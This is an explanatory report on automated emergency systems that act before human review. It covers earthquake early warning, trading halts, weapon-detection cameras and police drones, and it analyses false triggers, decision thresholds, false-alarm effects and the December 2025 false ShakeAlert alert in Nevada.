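# Automated crisis response before human review: false triggers, cascading errors and accountability

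## What an automated emergency response is and why it acts first

An automated crisis response is a system that detects a possible emergency and takes a first action without waiting for a person to confirm it. At 8:10 a.m. on 24 June 2026, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake began near Willits, in northern California. ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey (USGS) warning system for the West Coast, released its first message 5.5 seconds later. According to provisional estimates in ShakeAlert (2026), the message came about 26 seconds before the stronger waves reached Santa Rosa and 2 seconds before they reached Ukiah, but Willits got no advance warning.

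Other systems of this kind halt trading on stock exchanges, disconnect power equipment or send police drones. They act first mostly because there is too little time for a person to review the decision. McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues (2025), in *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes*, put the time to deliver an alert at 0.5 to 5 seconds for many users, and the time a person needs to drop, take cover and hold on at 5 to 15 seconds. At the slow end of both ranges, a seismologist would have had only 6 of Santa Rosa's 26 seconds to check the data and approve the alert. Ukiah had no time to spare, and the places nearest an epicentre, which usually shake hardest, always have the least time.

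The number of events is another reason to automate the first response. US stock exchanges use a mechanism called Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD) to stop trading in a single share when its price moves too far within minutes. The exchanges counted 97,195 occasions in 2025 on which a share reached its price limit (LULD Plan Operating Committee, *Annual Report for 2025*, 2026). That is nearly 390 on an average trading day, far too many for officials to judge each one in the 15 seconds that the rule allows.

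### Five steps, and what goes wrong at each

All these systems go through sensing, a trigger, an action, human review and recall, though some designers put the review before the action.

Sensors rarely measure an emergency directly and instead measure something that usually accompanies one. ShakeAlert collects data from about 1,400 seismic stations and some 950 satellite-positioning stations, while a weapon detector relies only on camera images and a police drone programme may rely only on what a caller says. Instruments can also break, or there can be too few of them in the right place. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) describes how, in December 2025, faulty readings led ShakeAlert to warn of a Nevada earthquake that never happened. The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* (2025) lists 41 public alerts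 between October 2019 and September 2023 and 12 missed earthquakes. ShakeAlert missed them partly because they struck at the edge of the sensor network or offshore, beyond it.

The trigger is the rule or model output that starts the action. In ShakeAlert, the process usually begins when at least four stations detect P-waves, the fast and mostly harmless waves that arrive before the damaging ones. Software estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude, then predicts the shaking at each place on the Modified Mercalli Intensity scale, which grades an earthquake by its local effects. Alerts go out when these estimates reach fixed thresholds. According to Earthquake Warning California, the state's warning programme, the MyShake phone app sounds at magnitude 4.5 where the forecast is at least "weak" shaking (intensity III), while the government's Wireless Emergency Alerts require magnitude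 5.0 and "light" shaking (intensity IV).

A false trigger is one that fires when there is no emergency. A missed emergency is a real one that fails to set off the trigger, or sets it off too late to help. ShakeAlert was late for much of the damaging shaking in July 2019, when earthquakes of magnitude 6.4 and 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest in southern California. McGuire and colleagues report that in the smaller earthquake, no recorded site with strong shaking (intensity VI or more) got a significant warning. In the larger one, data arrived late. The software of the time also relied too heavily on the first few seconds of each station's signal, so its magnitude estimate could not have reached 7.1 even with perfect data links. About 25–30% of the places with intensity VI could still have had a usable warning, but no recorded site with very strong shaking (intensity VII or more) could have had one,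 even with instant delivery.

A more ordinary error occurs when the earthquake is real but the first estimate of its size is wrong. The first estimate for a magnitude 5.5 earthquake at Prattville, California, in 2023 was 6.4, and it took five more seconds of data to correct it. To balance speed and accuracy, ShakeAlert limits alerts to within 100 km of the epicentre for the first five seconds, then sends them to the full area. At Prattville, this kept needless wireless alerts out of Sacramento.

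An alert can seem pointless to its recipient even when the system has not malfunctioned. On 24 June, many phones in the San Francisco Bay Area sounded an earthquake alert, though most people there felt nothing. Robert de Groot, a USGS scientist, explained in ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) that a low alert threshold gives people nearer the epicentre more time but also alerts others far away. The USGS tests new software for both effects. One measure is the share of strongly shaken places that get at least 10 seconds of warning. A second measure drops when wireless alerts go to places that barely shake, so alerting too wide an area to improve the first score would lower the second.

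An automated response can fail even when its trigger is right. In 2019, Wireless Emergency Alerts took from 4 seconds to tens of seconds to arrive, and the Congressional Research Service found that they often came after the shaking had started. Official claims of success therefore need careful reading. The California Governor's Office (2026) said that more than a million people received alerts in June before the shaking began, but many of them felt no noticeable shaking, and people in Willits, where it was strongest, got almost no advance warning.

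Human review can fail because it comes too late to matter, or because it is so rushed that it is hardly a check. At VOLT, a company whose software scans school cameras for threats, trained reviewers watch a few seconds of video before and after each flagged moment. Its chief executive told Education Week (2025) that he wants them to make a "quick, split-second decision without making mistakes", which is difficult for anyone. A reviewer who sees only the data that led to the software's mistake may also have no independent way to catch it.

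Recall means stopping or reversing an action already under way, including telling everyone who received an alert that it was wrong. A correction has to go through every channel the alert used and arrive before people act. It is hard to establish how fast that happens, even afterwards. Fang (2025) reports in *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada* that the USGS cancelled the Nevada alert after several minutes, while FOX Weather reports in *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* that it did so after roughly an hour.

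### Who can stop the action

Designers can give a person three degrees of authority over the first action, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens if that person does nothing.

In a review-first response, nothing happens until a person approves it. The firearm detection company ZeroEyes says it works this way, with former soldiers and police officers looking at every detection before any alert goes out. Most drone as first responder (DFR) programmes also require a person's approval first. In these programmes, police send a drone from a fixed site to an emergency call, usually before officers arrive. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a brief from a US centre that evaluates police technology, describes the routine in Brookhaven, Georgia, where an operator listens to the live emergency call, runs through a mental checklist and asks a rooftop pilot to launch.

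Under a time-limited veto, an automated action goes ahead unless a person stops it before the deadline. None of the earthquake, trading, weapon-detection or drone systems described here has a formal veto of this kind. A trading pause follows a 15-second wait and is avoided if a trader or trading program fills or cancels the quote that touched the limit. But they may be acting in their own interest, and no official has a duty to veto the pause if it isn't needed. A drone that launches itself comes closer to having a veto, because a supervisor can call it back during the minute or so of flight. A veto protects people only if someone is watching, understands what is happening and has enough time to object.

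In an act-first response, a person learns of the action only afterwards, so their inaction makes no difference, at least at first. Examples include the ShakeAlert earthquake warning system and daytime trading pauses in individual stocks.

The same industry can automate more of its response at some hours than at others. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) is the US securities regulator's approval of new rules for overnight trading. Fixed price limits will apply through the night, but a share that hits one will not pause automatically. Only the exchange that lists the share can halt it, at its own discretion. Software will still enforce the limits without anyone's approval, but a person will decide whether to take the more drastic step of halting trading.

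### How hard the action is to undo

How much human authority a system needs depends partly on what its first action does. Informing, observing, pausing and physically intervening range roughly from actions that operators can easily reverse to those whose effects have to be repaired.

An alert gives people information, and its sender can correct it with a second message but cannot undo what people did in between. NDTV's *How Phone Alerts Warn Millions Seconds Before Earthquakes* describes a man in Caracas who ran out of his house after an alert on his Android phone when earthquakes struck Venezuela in June 2026. That alert was real, but he would probably have run after a false one too. People who move about during strong shaking often get hurt.

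A camera drone observes and can fly home, but its recording remains. Police in Knoxville, Tennessee, plan to delete footage after 15 days unless they need it as evidence, according to Tom's Hardware's *New semi-autonomous 911 drones will reach nearly all of Knoxville*.

A trading halt is a temporary pause, which for a single share ordinarily lasts five minutes. A separate rule, which NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) sets out, stops the whole US stock market for at least 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close. Because these pauses end on their own, they are easier to tolerate than a shutdown that somebody must remember to lift, but people still can't recover the trades they wanted to make in the meantime.

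Physical intervention is usually the hardest kind of response to undo. According to the Congressional Research Service, an earthquake alert can, for example, trigger systems that slow trains, close pipeline valves, stop lifts at the nearest floor, turn traffic signals red and shut down production lines. Someone then has to make sure it is safe before restarting the line or reopening the valve.

The ladder is only a rough ranking, because an action's scale can matter more than its type. A train that slows for half a minute and speeds up again probably does less harm than a false alarm on a million phones. One trigger can also start several kinds of action at once. The organisations that distribute ShakeAlert's messages choose their own thresholds within USGS limits, and they act at predicted intensities anywhere from 2.5 to 5.5. Google's Android alerts, for example, send a silent notice to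 places where the predicted shaking is weak, and send a loud alert that overrides the phone's settings only where the predicted intensity is V or more.

### Time budgets

The time available varies considerably between systems, and so does the quality of the figures. McGuire and colleagues draw theirs from the record of a working system, and the trading times are written into the rules, but the ZeroEyes figures come from a company selling a product. ZeroEyes' *Trusted by Design* advertises "as fast as 3-5 seconds" from detection through the human check to the alert, whereas the company's page on its operations centre gives the same 3 to 5 seconds for verification to notification. If the timing starts only at verification, it may leave out the time the reviewer spends deciding. Either way, the figure is a best case, and buyers should not plan around it.

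| Response | Time budget | Person before the action? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake alert | First message about 4–6 s after a shallow earthquake starts in a well-instrumented area; then 0.5–5 s to reach many phones | No | McGuire and colleagues |
| Trading halt, single share | 15 s at the price limit, then a five-minute pause | No | LULD Plan Operating Committee |
| Camera weapon alert | 3–5 s at best (vendor's claim) | Yes, a reviewer approves | ZeroEyes |
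| Drone, Brookhaven | 70 s average response time in 2024 | Yes, an operator and a pilot | CJTTEC |
| Drone, Knoxville | Launch within seconds of a call; nearly any area within 90 s (planned) | "Semi-autonomous" | Tom's Hardware |

Most of a drone's response time is spent flying. Ten seconds of human judgement before launch would add about a seventh to Brookhaven's average response time, whereas the same delay in Ukiah would have lasted five times as long as the earthquake warning itself. The case for acting first is therefore much weaker for drones than for earthquakes, unless launches are too frequent for people to attend to them all.

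### Fixed rules, learned models and AI that chooses

Trading halts follow fixed rules. For a large-company share trading at $25, the ordinary limits are 5% either way, $23.75 and $26.25, so anyone can calculate them in advance. ShakeAlert also compares its forecasts with fixed thresholds, but the forecasts are estimates from a few seconds of data, so a fixed rule does not guarantee a predictable result.

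Weapon detectors use learned models. Engineers train the software on example images, about a million in ZeroEyes' case, rather than writing rules for what a gun looks like, and it flags whatever resembles the examples closely enough. Its mistakes are harder to foresee than those of software that follows written rules. That may be why VOLT, ZeroEyes and their competitor Omnilert all have a person check a detection before it triggers an alarm. Omnilert also lets school officials review the detections themselves.

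So in late 2026, systems with fixed rules tend to act without human review, while those with learned models tend to wait for it. Drones may break this pattern. CJTTEC's brief describes external sensors, such as gunshot detectors, launching drones with minimal human intervention, and these detectors have to classify noises much as camera systems classify shapes. The brief is a little inconsistent about how established this is, listing automatic launch among existing methods but elsewhere calling it the "next evolution" of these programmes. In its one detailed example, Miami Beach police fly most missions by hand, use automatic flight in specific situations and are testing a launch triggered by an officer's request for backup, so a person still starts the process.

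Earthquake alerting is the most established of these uses. Mexico opened the first public system in 1991, and Japan, Taiwan, Turkey, Italy and others have their own. Google's Android system, which uses the motion sensors in ordinary phones, sends warnings for about 60 earthquakes a month, to an average of 18 million phones. Automated physical responses are also in use. *As Trump erodes the nation's disaster response*, a Californian government release published on EIN Presswire in spring 2026, says that the state's warning technology is part of automated actions that can include slowing trains and opening fire station doors. In share trading, the automatic daytime pauses in single shares were triggered 10,763 times in 2025. Camera weapon detection with human approval is on sale and in use, and several dozen of the estimated 1,700 US police agencies that fly drones run a drone as first responder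 (DFR) programme.

Other items are still announcements. Exchanges expect the overnight price limits to start on 6 December 2026. Knoxville has published its targets for drones but has no results yet. In October, Slashdot's *Google Updates Android Earthquake Alerts With 200+ Regions* (2026) reported Google's extension of its phone alerts from 98 regions to more than 200. The system was already working, but it has no record yet in the new regions.

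An AI system that chose among several responses would go further than any of the systems in the table. It would receive a report of trouble and decide whether to send a drone or a patrol car, lock a door, warn the neighbourhood or do nothing. In the drone programmes that CJTTEC describes, staff make that choice, weighing the weather, the type of call and whether to divert a drone already in the air. None of the systems in the table lets a model make this choice, so their operating records can't be used to judge how well a model would make it.

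## When acting before review is worth the risk

Sensors pick up harmless things that resemble emergencies. A bang can be a gunshot or a firework, and a dark shape in someone's hand can be a gun or a phone. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling such cases apart, is based on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a reading in an emergency divided by its probability without one. If a shape appears in 1% of images of people with guns and in 0.002% of other images, its likelihood ratio is 500.

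The trigger fires when the likelihood ratio passes a threshold. Among all rules with the same rate of false triggers, this one misses the fewest real emergencies, a standard result known as the Neyman–Pearson lemma and given in the survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021). Once designers have the best rule for a sensor, they can only choose where to set the threshold. A higher threshold reduces false triggers but misses more real emergencies with ambiguous readings. To reduce both errors together, designers need a better sensor or more data.

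Even perfect knowledge of an earthquake would not remove this trade-off. In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) simulated 10 million earthquakes and an imaginary warning system that instantly knew the size and position of each one. The system still made mistakes, because real shaking typically differs from the forecast by a factor of about two. The table shows the results for a user who suffers damage when the ground accelerates at more than 20% of gravity. An alert counts as false if the shaking at the user's site stayed below that level, even though the earthquake was real.

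| User acts when the chance of damage is at least | Damaging earthquakes missed | Alerts that prove false | Net loss avoided if damage costs 100 times as much as acting | Net loss avoided if damage costs twice as much as acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| 50% | 72% | 31% | 28% | 8% |
| 10% | 27% | 70% | 71% | −49% |
| 5% | about 16% | 79% | 80% | about −116% |

Minson and colleagues report the error rates in the first three rows, the 79% of false alerts in the last row, and the savings of 28% and 80% for the user in the fourth column. The other figures follow from their formula. The system misses most damaging earthquakes at the 50% threshold because small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones. Only a tiny fraction of the small ones shake much harder than expected, but that fraction still outnumbers the large earthquakes.

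The last two columns show why no threshold suits everyone. Someone who drops under a desk loses only a few seconds, so a low threshold works best for them, even if four in five alerts are false. A factory whose shutdown costs half as much as the damage would lose money at that threshold. In an example from Minson and colleagues, a printer can spend $200 stopping the presses to prevent a $1,000 jam, so even a flawless warning system could save at most 80% of the loss. Minson and colleagues doubt that earthquake alerts suit nuclear power plants, since an emergency shutdown costs more than $250 million.

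### What waiting buys

Most sensors deliver a stream of readings, so a designer can also wait for more data before acting. The theory of when to stop waiting and act is called quickest change detection. One of its standard methods, CUSUM (cumulative sum), keeps a running total. Each reading adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is positive if the reading points to an emergency and negative if it points to normal conditions. The total never falls below zero, so a long quiet spell doesn't delay detection of a later emergency. The trigger fires when the total reaches the threshold.

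Xie and colleagues demonstrate CUSUM on simulated noise whose average rises from 0 to 0.1 after 500 readings, a change too small to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the change 60 readings after it happened. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but produced a false alarm at reading 112. A delay of 60 readings is one second if the sensor delivers 60 readings a second, and two months if it delivers one a day.

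Nobody knows in advance when an emergency will start, so a detector that runs continuously has no single probability of false alarm. Engineers count the average time until a false alarm instead, or its inverse, the false alarm rate, as *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains. When false alarms are rare, the average delay of the best methods is roughly:

delay = |log(false alarm rate)| / D

D measures how strongly each reading taken during the emergency differs from normal, on average. Because of the logarithm, every tenfold cut in false alarms requires the same number of extra readings. In the simulated example D is 0.005, so each tenfold cut adds about 460 readings, or nearly 8 seconds at 60 readings a second. If the change were ten times as large, the same cut would require fewer than five extra readings, so waiting adds little delay when the signal is strong. The formula assumes that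 designers know what normal readings look like. A broken instrument can produce readings that fit no expected pattern, as happened before ShakeAlert's false Nevada warning, and then the calculated false alarm rate is unreliable.

US stock exchanges can wait 15 seconds before halting trading in a share that hits its price limit, because most such cases end without a halt. In 2025, roughly eight in nine ended within the wait.

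Earthquake warnings leave less time for review. PreventionWeb's *Early earthquake warning! New study examines safety potentials and limits* quotes researchers who say that people get much longer warnings if they act as soon as an earthquake begins, without waiting to see whether it grows. Men-Andrin Meier, one of the researchers, lists actions that cause little enough disruption to take this early, such as slowing trains, putting down saws or chemicals and backing away from warehouse racks. In *How low should we alert?*, Saunders, Minson and Baltay Sundstrom (2022) looked for thresholds that produce many correct alerts while limiting most precautionary alerts to places that will probably feel some shaking. Those thresholds also gave the longest warnings.

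### Why nearly every trigger can be false

A detector can be extremely accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it fires if real emergencies are rare enough. Suppose a network has 7,000 cameras, about as many as the school system in Baltimore County, Maryland, and each camera produces one false trigger every 1,000 days. If one real gun appears in front of the cameras each year and the software always detects it, the network will produce about 2,555 false alarms a year and one correct alert.

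The network then produces 7 false triggers a day, or 2,555 a year, against one correct trigger. The positive predictive value, the share of triggers that correspond to real emergencies, is 1 in 2,556, or about 0.04%. If the software examines one image per second from each camera, it makes only one mistake in every 86.4 million images. Each camera could make no more than one mistake in 7,000 years for half the triggers to be real.

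The same calculation also works with odds. The odds of an emergency after the reading equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Even a likelihood ratio of 500 raises odds of one in a million to only one in 2,000.

The cameras can still be useful with a predictive value this low, but whoever receives a trigger should treat it as a reason to look. Any action taken before someone looks will almost always affect people without guns. Whether acting that early is acceptable depends on what the action is.

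### The decision rule

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed choosing between a person and a machine by comparing the expected costs of their misses and false alarms, given how often failures occur. The same approach yields a rule for a trigger that has just fired, when the choice is between acting first and reviewing first. It needs five quantities:

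- p is the probability that the emergency is real.
- H is the harm that waiting for review does in a real emergency.
- c is the harm that a false action does before recall.
- r is the chance that review catches a false trigger.
- M is the expected harm, per real emergency, of a reviewer wrongly cancelling the response.

Acting first does avoidable harm only when the trigger is false, so its expected harm is:

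(1 − p)c

Reviewing first does harm in two ways. If the emergency is real, people suffer from the delay and from the occasional wrong cancellation. If it is false, the reviewer may fail to notice, and the action goes ahead anyway. The expected harm is:

p(H + M) + (1 − p)(1 − r)c

Acting first is better when the first expression is smaller than the second. Subtracting (1 − p)(1 − r)c from both sides leaves (1 − p)rc < p(H + M), which rearranges to:

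p > rc/(rc + H + M)

Two extreme cases help check the threshold. If reviewers never catch a false trigger, r and the threshold are both zero, because review only adds delay. If waiting is harmless and reviewers never cancel a real response, H and M are both zero, so the threshold is 1 and the system should always wait.

Suppose a phone alert about an earthquake causes 1 unit of harm when it makes someone dive under a desk needlessly. A reviewer would catch 90% of false triggers but take longer than the warning lasts, so waiting would lose protection worth 100 units. M is zero because no protection is left to cancel by the time the reviewer decides. The threshold is 0.9/(0.9 + 100), or about 0.9%, so acting first is right even if only one alert in a hundred is real. In the simulation by Minson and colleagues, 21% of alerts were correct even at the lowest threshold in the table, well above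 the 0.9% needed.

For an armed dispatch, let 1 unit be the harm of sending armed officers to confront someone who has no gun, including the fear it causes and the small chance that the officers shoot. Suppose that review catches 95% of false triggers and that the delay adds 20 units of harm in a real emergency. Suppose also that reviewers wrongly dismiss 3% of real guns and that each such mistake causes 1,000 units of harm, so M is 30. The threshold is 0.95/(0.95 + 50), or about 1.9%. The illustrative camera network reaches 0.04%, so a person should check first.

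These harm estimates are guesses, and others would choose different ones. But given the network's predictive value, acting before review would be right only if delay and wrong cancellations together did about 2,400 times as much harm in a real emergency as one false dispatch does. Someone could reach that ratio by treating a false dispatch as almost harmless, so the argument depends largely on how much it harms the person the officers confront.

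The answer changes if the same trigger starts a milder action. Suppose it locks a school's outer doors, which staff can unlock within seconds. A false lock might do a thousandth of the harm of a false dispatch. Locking the doors also protects people less, so let H and M together be 10 units. The threshold falls to about 0.01%, and the same doubtful trigger is now enough to justify locking the doors at once. A designer can therefore split the response, locking the doors immediately and holding the dispatch until someone has looked at the image.

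An action can have a low c because it does little harm or because people can reverse it before the harm builds up. A phone alert can have a low c only for the first reason, since people who have already taken cover can't undo it. The faster people can release a door lock, the lower the threshold for locking the door before review.

The rule only compares acting first with reviewing first. Ignoring the trigger may be better than either if the response would do more harm than good even in many real emergencies. The rule also assumes that p is known, but it hardly ever is for rare events. If three guns appeared on camera one year and none the next, the network's measured predictive value would fall from 0.12% to zero without any change in the software.

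### Do false alarms make people stop responding?

The rule treats each false trigger as a separate event, but people remember false alarms. If false alarms make people less likely to respond to later warnings (the "cry wolf" effect), a false alert today adds to the harm in a future emergency. Most of the field evidence on this effect comes from US tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false. Human forecasters issue these warnings, and people usually have minutes to respond, so the findings may not fully apply to automated phone alerts that give only a few seconds.

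Casualty records provide the most direct evidence on whether false alarms lead to harm. Simmons and Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, controlling for other influences on casualties. Where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and expected injuries 14–32% higher. The result held when they defined the local area and the period in different ways. But casualty records don't show whether the victims had ignored a warning, and places with many false alarms may differ in ways the study didn't control for.

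Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 households after 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, usually within a few weeks, and asked what they had done. Each one-point rise in the percentage of a county's warnings that were false was associated with about 2% lower odds of taking any protective action and about 5% lower odds of taking shelter. For a ten-point rise, the odds were about 18% and 39% lower, respectively. However, only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part, and the researchers urge caution.

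In the same study, almost two-thirds of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although most of the counties had rates above 50%. Puzzlingly, the official rate predicted whether people acted, but their own beliefs about the frequency didn't. If false alarms do change behaviour, the effect apparently doesn't depend on people keeping track of how often they happen.

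Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no cry wolf effect in four online surveys of 4,162 adults in the south-eastern United States. The actual share of false warnings in respondents' counties did not predict whether they said they had acted on a warning, and those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had. On average, respondents guessed that 39% of warnings were false. After a false alarm, 57.9% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, though 38.3% said they would second-guess them.

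This sample is much larger, but what people say they would do after a false alarm is weak evidence of what they will do. A real effect would also be hard to find by comparing counties, because their false alarm rates differed so little. The average respondent lived in a county where about 87% of warnings were false, and about 30% of respondents lived in one where 100% were.

Laboratory results are just as mixed. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports that designers of industrial alarms set thresholds very low to avoid missing anything. It cites studies in which operators who had experienced many false alarms trusted the system less and responded more slowly. But *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports an experiment in which people ignored unreliable warnings whether the error rate was high or low. It also cites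 driving-simulator studies in which compliance barely changed as false alarms increased.

These studies suggest that tornado warnings probably have some cry wolf effect, but they don't establish how large it is. US forecasters have already acted on the possibility. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes James Spann, a television meteorologist in Alabama, who blames false alarms for deaths in 2011, when almost 80% of warnings in Birmingham were false. According to Lim and colleagues, the share of false warnings has fallen nationally since 2012, but forecasters have also detected a smaller share of tornadoes and given people less time to prepare.

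Missed emergencies also damage trust. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* contrasts the 1976–77 evacuation around the La Soufrière volcano with the failure to give adequate warning at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia. Later reviewers judged the evacuation justified although no major eruption followed, while officials at Nevado del Ruiz drew lasting criticism. The paper suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, like fire-danger ratings, so that people don't treat the absence of an eruption as a failed prediction.

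The decision rule can account for a cry wolf effect by using a larger c. Suppose that each false phone alert leads 1% of recipients to ignore the next real one, and that each of them loses protection worth 100 units as a result. That adds 1 unit to the original harm of 1 and raises the threshold from 0.9% to about 1.8%. Acting first would still be right for most earthquake alerts. An effect ten times as strong would raise the threshold to about 9%, which could change some decisions.

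### Harms that the rule adds up wrongly

The rule also assumes that one response doesn't set off another. If it does, as in stock market flash crashes, the harm from a false action can be many times c.

Another problem is that the rule adds up harm without regard to who suffers it. This is fine for the printer deciding whether to stop the presses, because the same business loses from false alerts, gains from correct ones and can choose its own threshold. A phone alert is similar, since almost everyone who ducks needlessly could need the warning another day. But with an armed dispatch, the person whom officers confront by mistake suffers most of the harm, while everyone in the building shares the benefit. If the software makes more mistakes about some people than others, the same few may be harmed repeatedly, and the total could still favour acting first.

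Giving the harm to them extra weight in c would raise the threshold, but a large enough benefit to others could still outweigh that harm. A school or police force that wants to rule this out needs a separate limit on what an unreviewed action may do to any one person.

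## False alerts from sensor networks: earthquakes and evacuations

Requiring several sensors to agree can make a trigger more reliable. A camera system that misclassifies a phone as a gun can raise an alarm on its own, whereas ShakeAlert needs readings from at least four stations. In its first six years of public alerts, ShakeAlert never warned of an earthquake that hadn't happened. It first did so in December 2025, after five stations gave consistent but wrong readings.

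### From the ground to the phone

A seismic station continuously measures ground motion and registers a trigger when the motion jumps well above its usual level. Harmless things cause such jumps all the time. Jeff McGuire, ShakeAlert's chief scientist, gave construction work and big trucks as examples in FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025).

A processing centre then checks whether triggers at several stations could come from one earthquake, a step called association. P-waves travel through the Earth's crust at roughly 6 km per second, so a station 20 km farther from the epicentre should trigger about three seconds later. If the triggers fit this kind of pattern, the software treats them as a single event and works out where it began. McGuire said the four stations have to be about 20 km apart, so one passing truck can't set off all of them.

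The software then estimates the magnitude. A small earthquake nearby and a large one far away can shake a station equally hard, so the software needs the right distance to get the magnitude right. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (2026), a USGS paper, names three methods that ShakeAlert uses. One treats the earthquake as a single point, another estimates how much of the fault is breaking, and a third uses satellite positioning to measure how far the ground has moved. The paper examines a magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino in December 2024. Data from most stations arrived in under two seconds, and the places that shook hard enough for possible damage had at most 5 to 55 seconds of warning.

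An error in the estimated magnitude changes which areas get the alert. The first estimate for the Willits earthquake of June 2026 was too high, and the warning reached as far as Reno, Nevada, more than 180 miles away. *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans* (Palma, 2026) quotes Christie Rowe, director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, who would rather get an alert and feel nothing than miss one that mattered. Her preference makes sense for an action as easy as ducking under a desk, unless false alerts turn out to make people much more likely to ignore later ones.

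If the estimates pass the alert thresholds, the system sends alerts to phones. The *California Earthquake Early Warning Business Plan Update* (2026), from the state's emergency management office (Cal OES), reports that for an earthquake at Highland Park, Los Angeles, in August 2024, detection and processing took about four and a half seconds and delivery took another second.

The delivery step can also produce a false alert without any sensor reading. In October 2023, a test of the MyShake app meant for 10:19 a.m. woke people at 3:19 a.m. because someone had scheduled it in Greenwich Mean Time. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *ShakeAlert sends false alarm about magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada, California* lists this among the system's earlier misfires.

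### The alert of 4 December 2025

Just after 8:07 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert issued a message reporting a magnitude 5.9 earthquake 14 miles east of Carson City, Nevada. Its automatic summary predicted moderate shaking in Carson City in about 7 seconds and light shaking in Reno in about 12, but no shaking occurred.

The estimate was high enough to set off every kind of phone alert. Under ShakeAlert's rules, Wireless Emergency Alerts go to the area where light shaking is predicted, which included Reno but not Sacramento. MyShake has a lower threshold and reaches farther. SFist's *That 5.9M Earthquake Warning Out of Nevada* (2025) reported that millions of people received the alert, including some in the San Francisco Bay Area. That was an early press figure, and ShakeAlert's scientists were still waiting for a count from phone companies. KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered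 by 'Something Out in the Field'* reported that at least one television station, KTVU, covered the earthquake as news.

Staff reviewed the alert only after it had gone out. McGuire said that staff on round-the-clock watch checked the data, decided that the alert was false and removed the event from the USGS web pages. The event also disappeared from the MyShake app. One user said online that the app had woken her and that it listed no earthquake when she looked again. When an entry vanishes without explanation, users can't tell whether the danger has passed or the app is broken.

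A public explanation took longer. SFist reported that the USGS posted its announcement on X at 8:45, about 38 minutes after the alert. MyShake's team at Berkeley posted its own statement at 9:55. News reports disagree about whether the cancellation took several minutes or roughly an hour, possibly because some are timing the deletion and others the announcement.

Some 911 centres reportedly received heavy call volumes. Lyon County, where the earthquake had supposedly begun, told residents there was no hazard and asked them not to call 911 (2 News Nevada, 2025). A false alert can therefore delay help for people with real emergencies, even if everyone who receives it stays safe.

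On 13 January 2026, USGS published a preliminary analysis of what went wrong at each of the five stations, all near the California–Nevada border. Three produced false readings because communications between Reno and ShakeAlert's processing centres were malfunctioning. The fourth had a malfunctioning seismometer. The fifth was in an urban area and picked up local noise, which is common at such stations but rarely strong enough to cause concern.

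Scientists had given a somewhat different account in December. In *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025), Rowe says a faulty power system at one Nevada station played a part. Angie Lux, a Berkeley scientist who works on earthquake warnings, adds that the malfunctioning station caused the data transmission problems. The January analysis doesn't mention a power fault, so it is unclear whether that fault also explains the broken seismometer.

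Lux said that the software should have discarded the bad data. USGS conceded that its safeguards were insufficient and said it was changing how the software recognises and processes false triggers. Operators also temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations, which removed a source of false readings but left fewer instruments to detect a real earthquake there. Five members of Congress asked for an explanation, but USGS does not appear to have published a fuller technical report since January or described the finished software changes.

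### Common-cause failure

Requiring several stations to agree works well only if they go wrong independently. In a common-cause failure, one fault makes several supposedly independent sensors or safeguards fail together, as the communications fault did with three of the five stations.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five stations has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a false reading in any short time window. If the stations fail independently, the chance that all five do so in the same window is (1/1,000)⁵, or one in 10¹⁵. If a single shared fault, also with a 1 in 1,000 chance, produces three of the readings, only two more independent false readings are needed. The chance then rises to one in 10⁹, a million times higher.

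The table converts these chances into waiting times, assuming each window lasts 10 seconds. It also includes two variations suggested by accounts of the Nevada alert. All the numbers are illustrative, not estimates for ShakeAlert.

| Assumption | Chance per window | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent false readings | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 317 million years |
| One fault causes three readings; the other two are independent | 1 in 10⁹ | 317 years |
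| The same, but the urban station misfires in 1 window in 100 | 1 in 10⁸ | 32 years |
| One fault causes four readings; the fifth is independent | 1 in 10⁶ | About four months |

A large network contains many groups of neighbouring stations. If 100 groups had this weakness, and each produced a false alert about once every 317 years, the network would produce one about every three years.

The network needs stations that use different links and power supplies. Adding stations to the same faulty link would not help, because they would repeat the same error. Keeping stations 20 km apart does not help either, because distant stations can share a link. Cal OES is connecting many of California's stations to the state's microwave network, which gives their data another route. About 30% of stations need maintenance in an average month, for anything from a software update to a severed cable.

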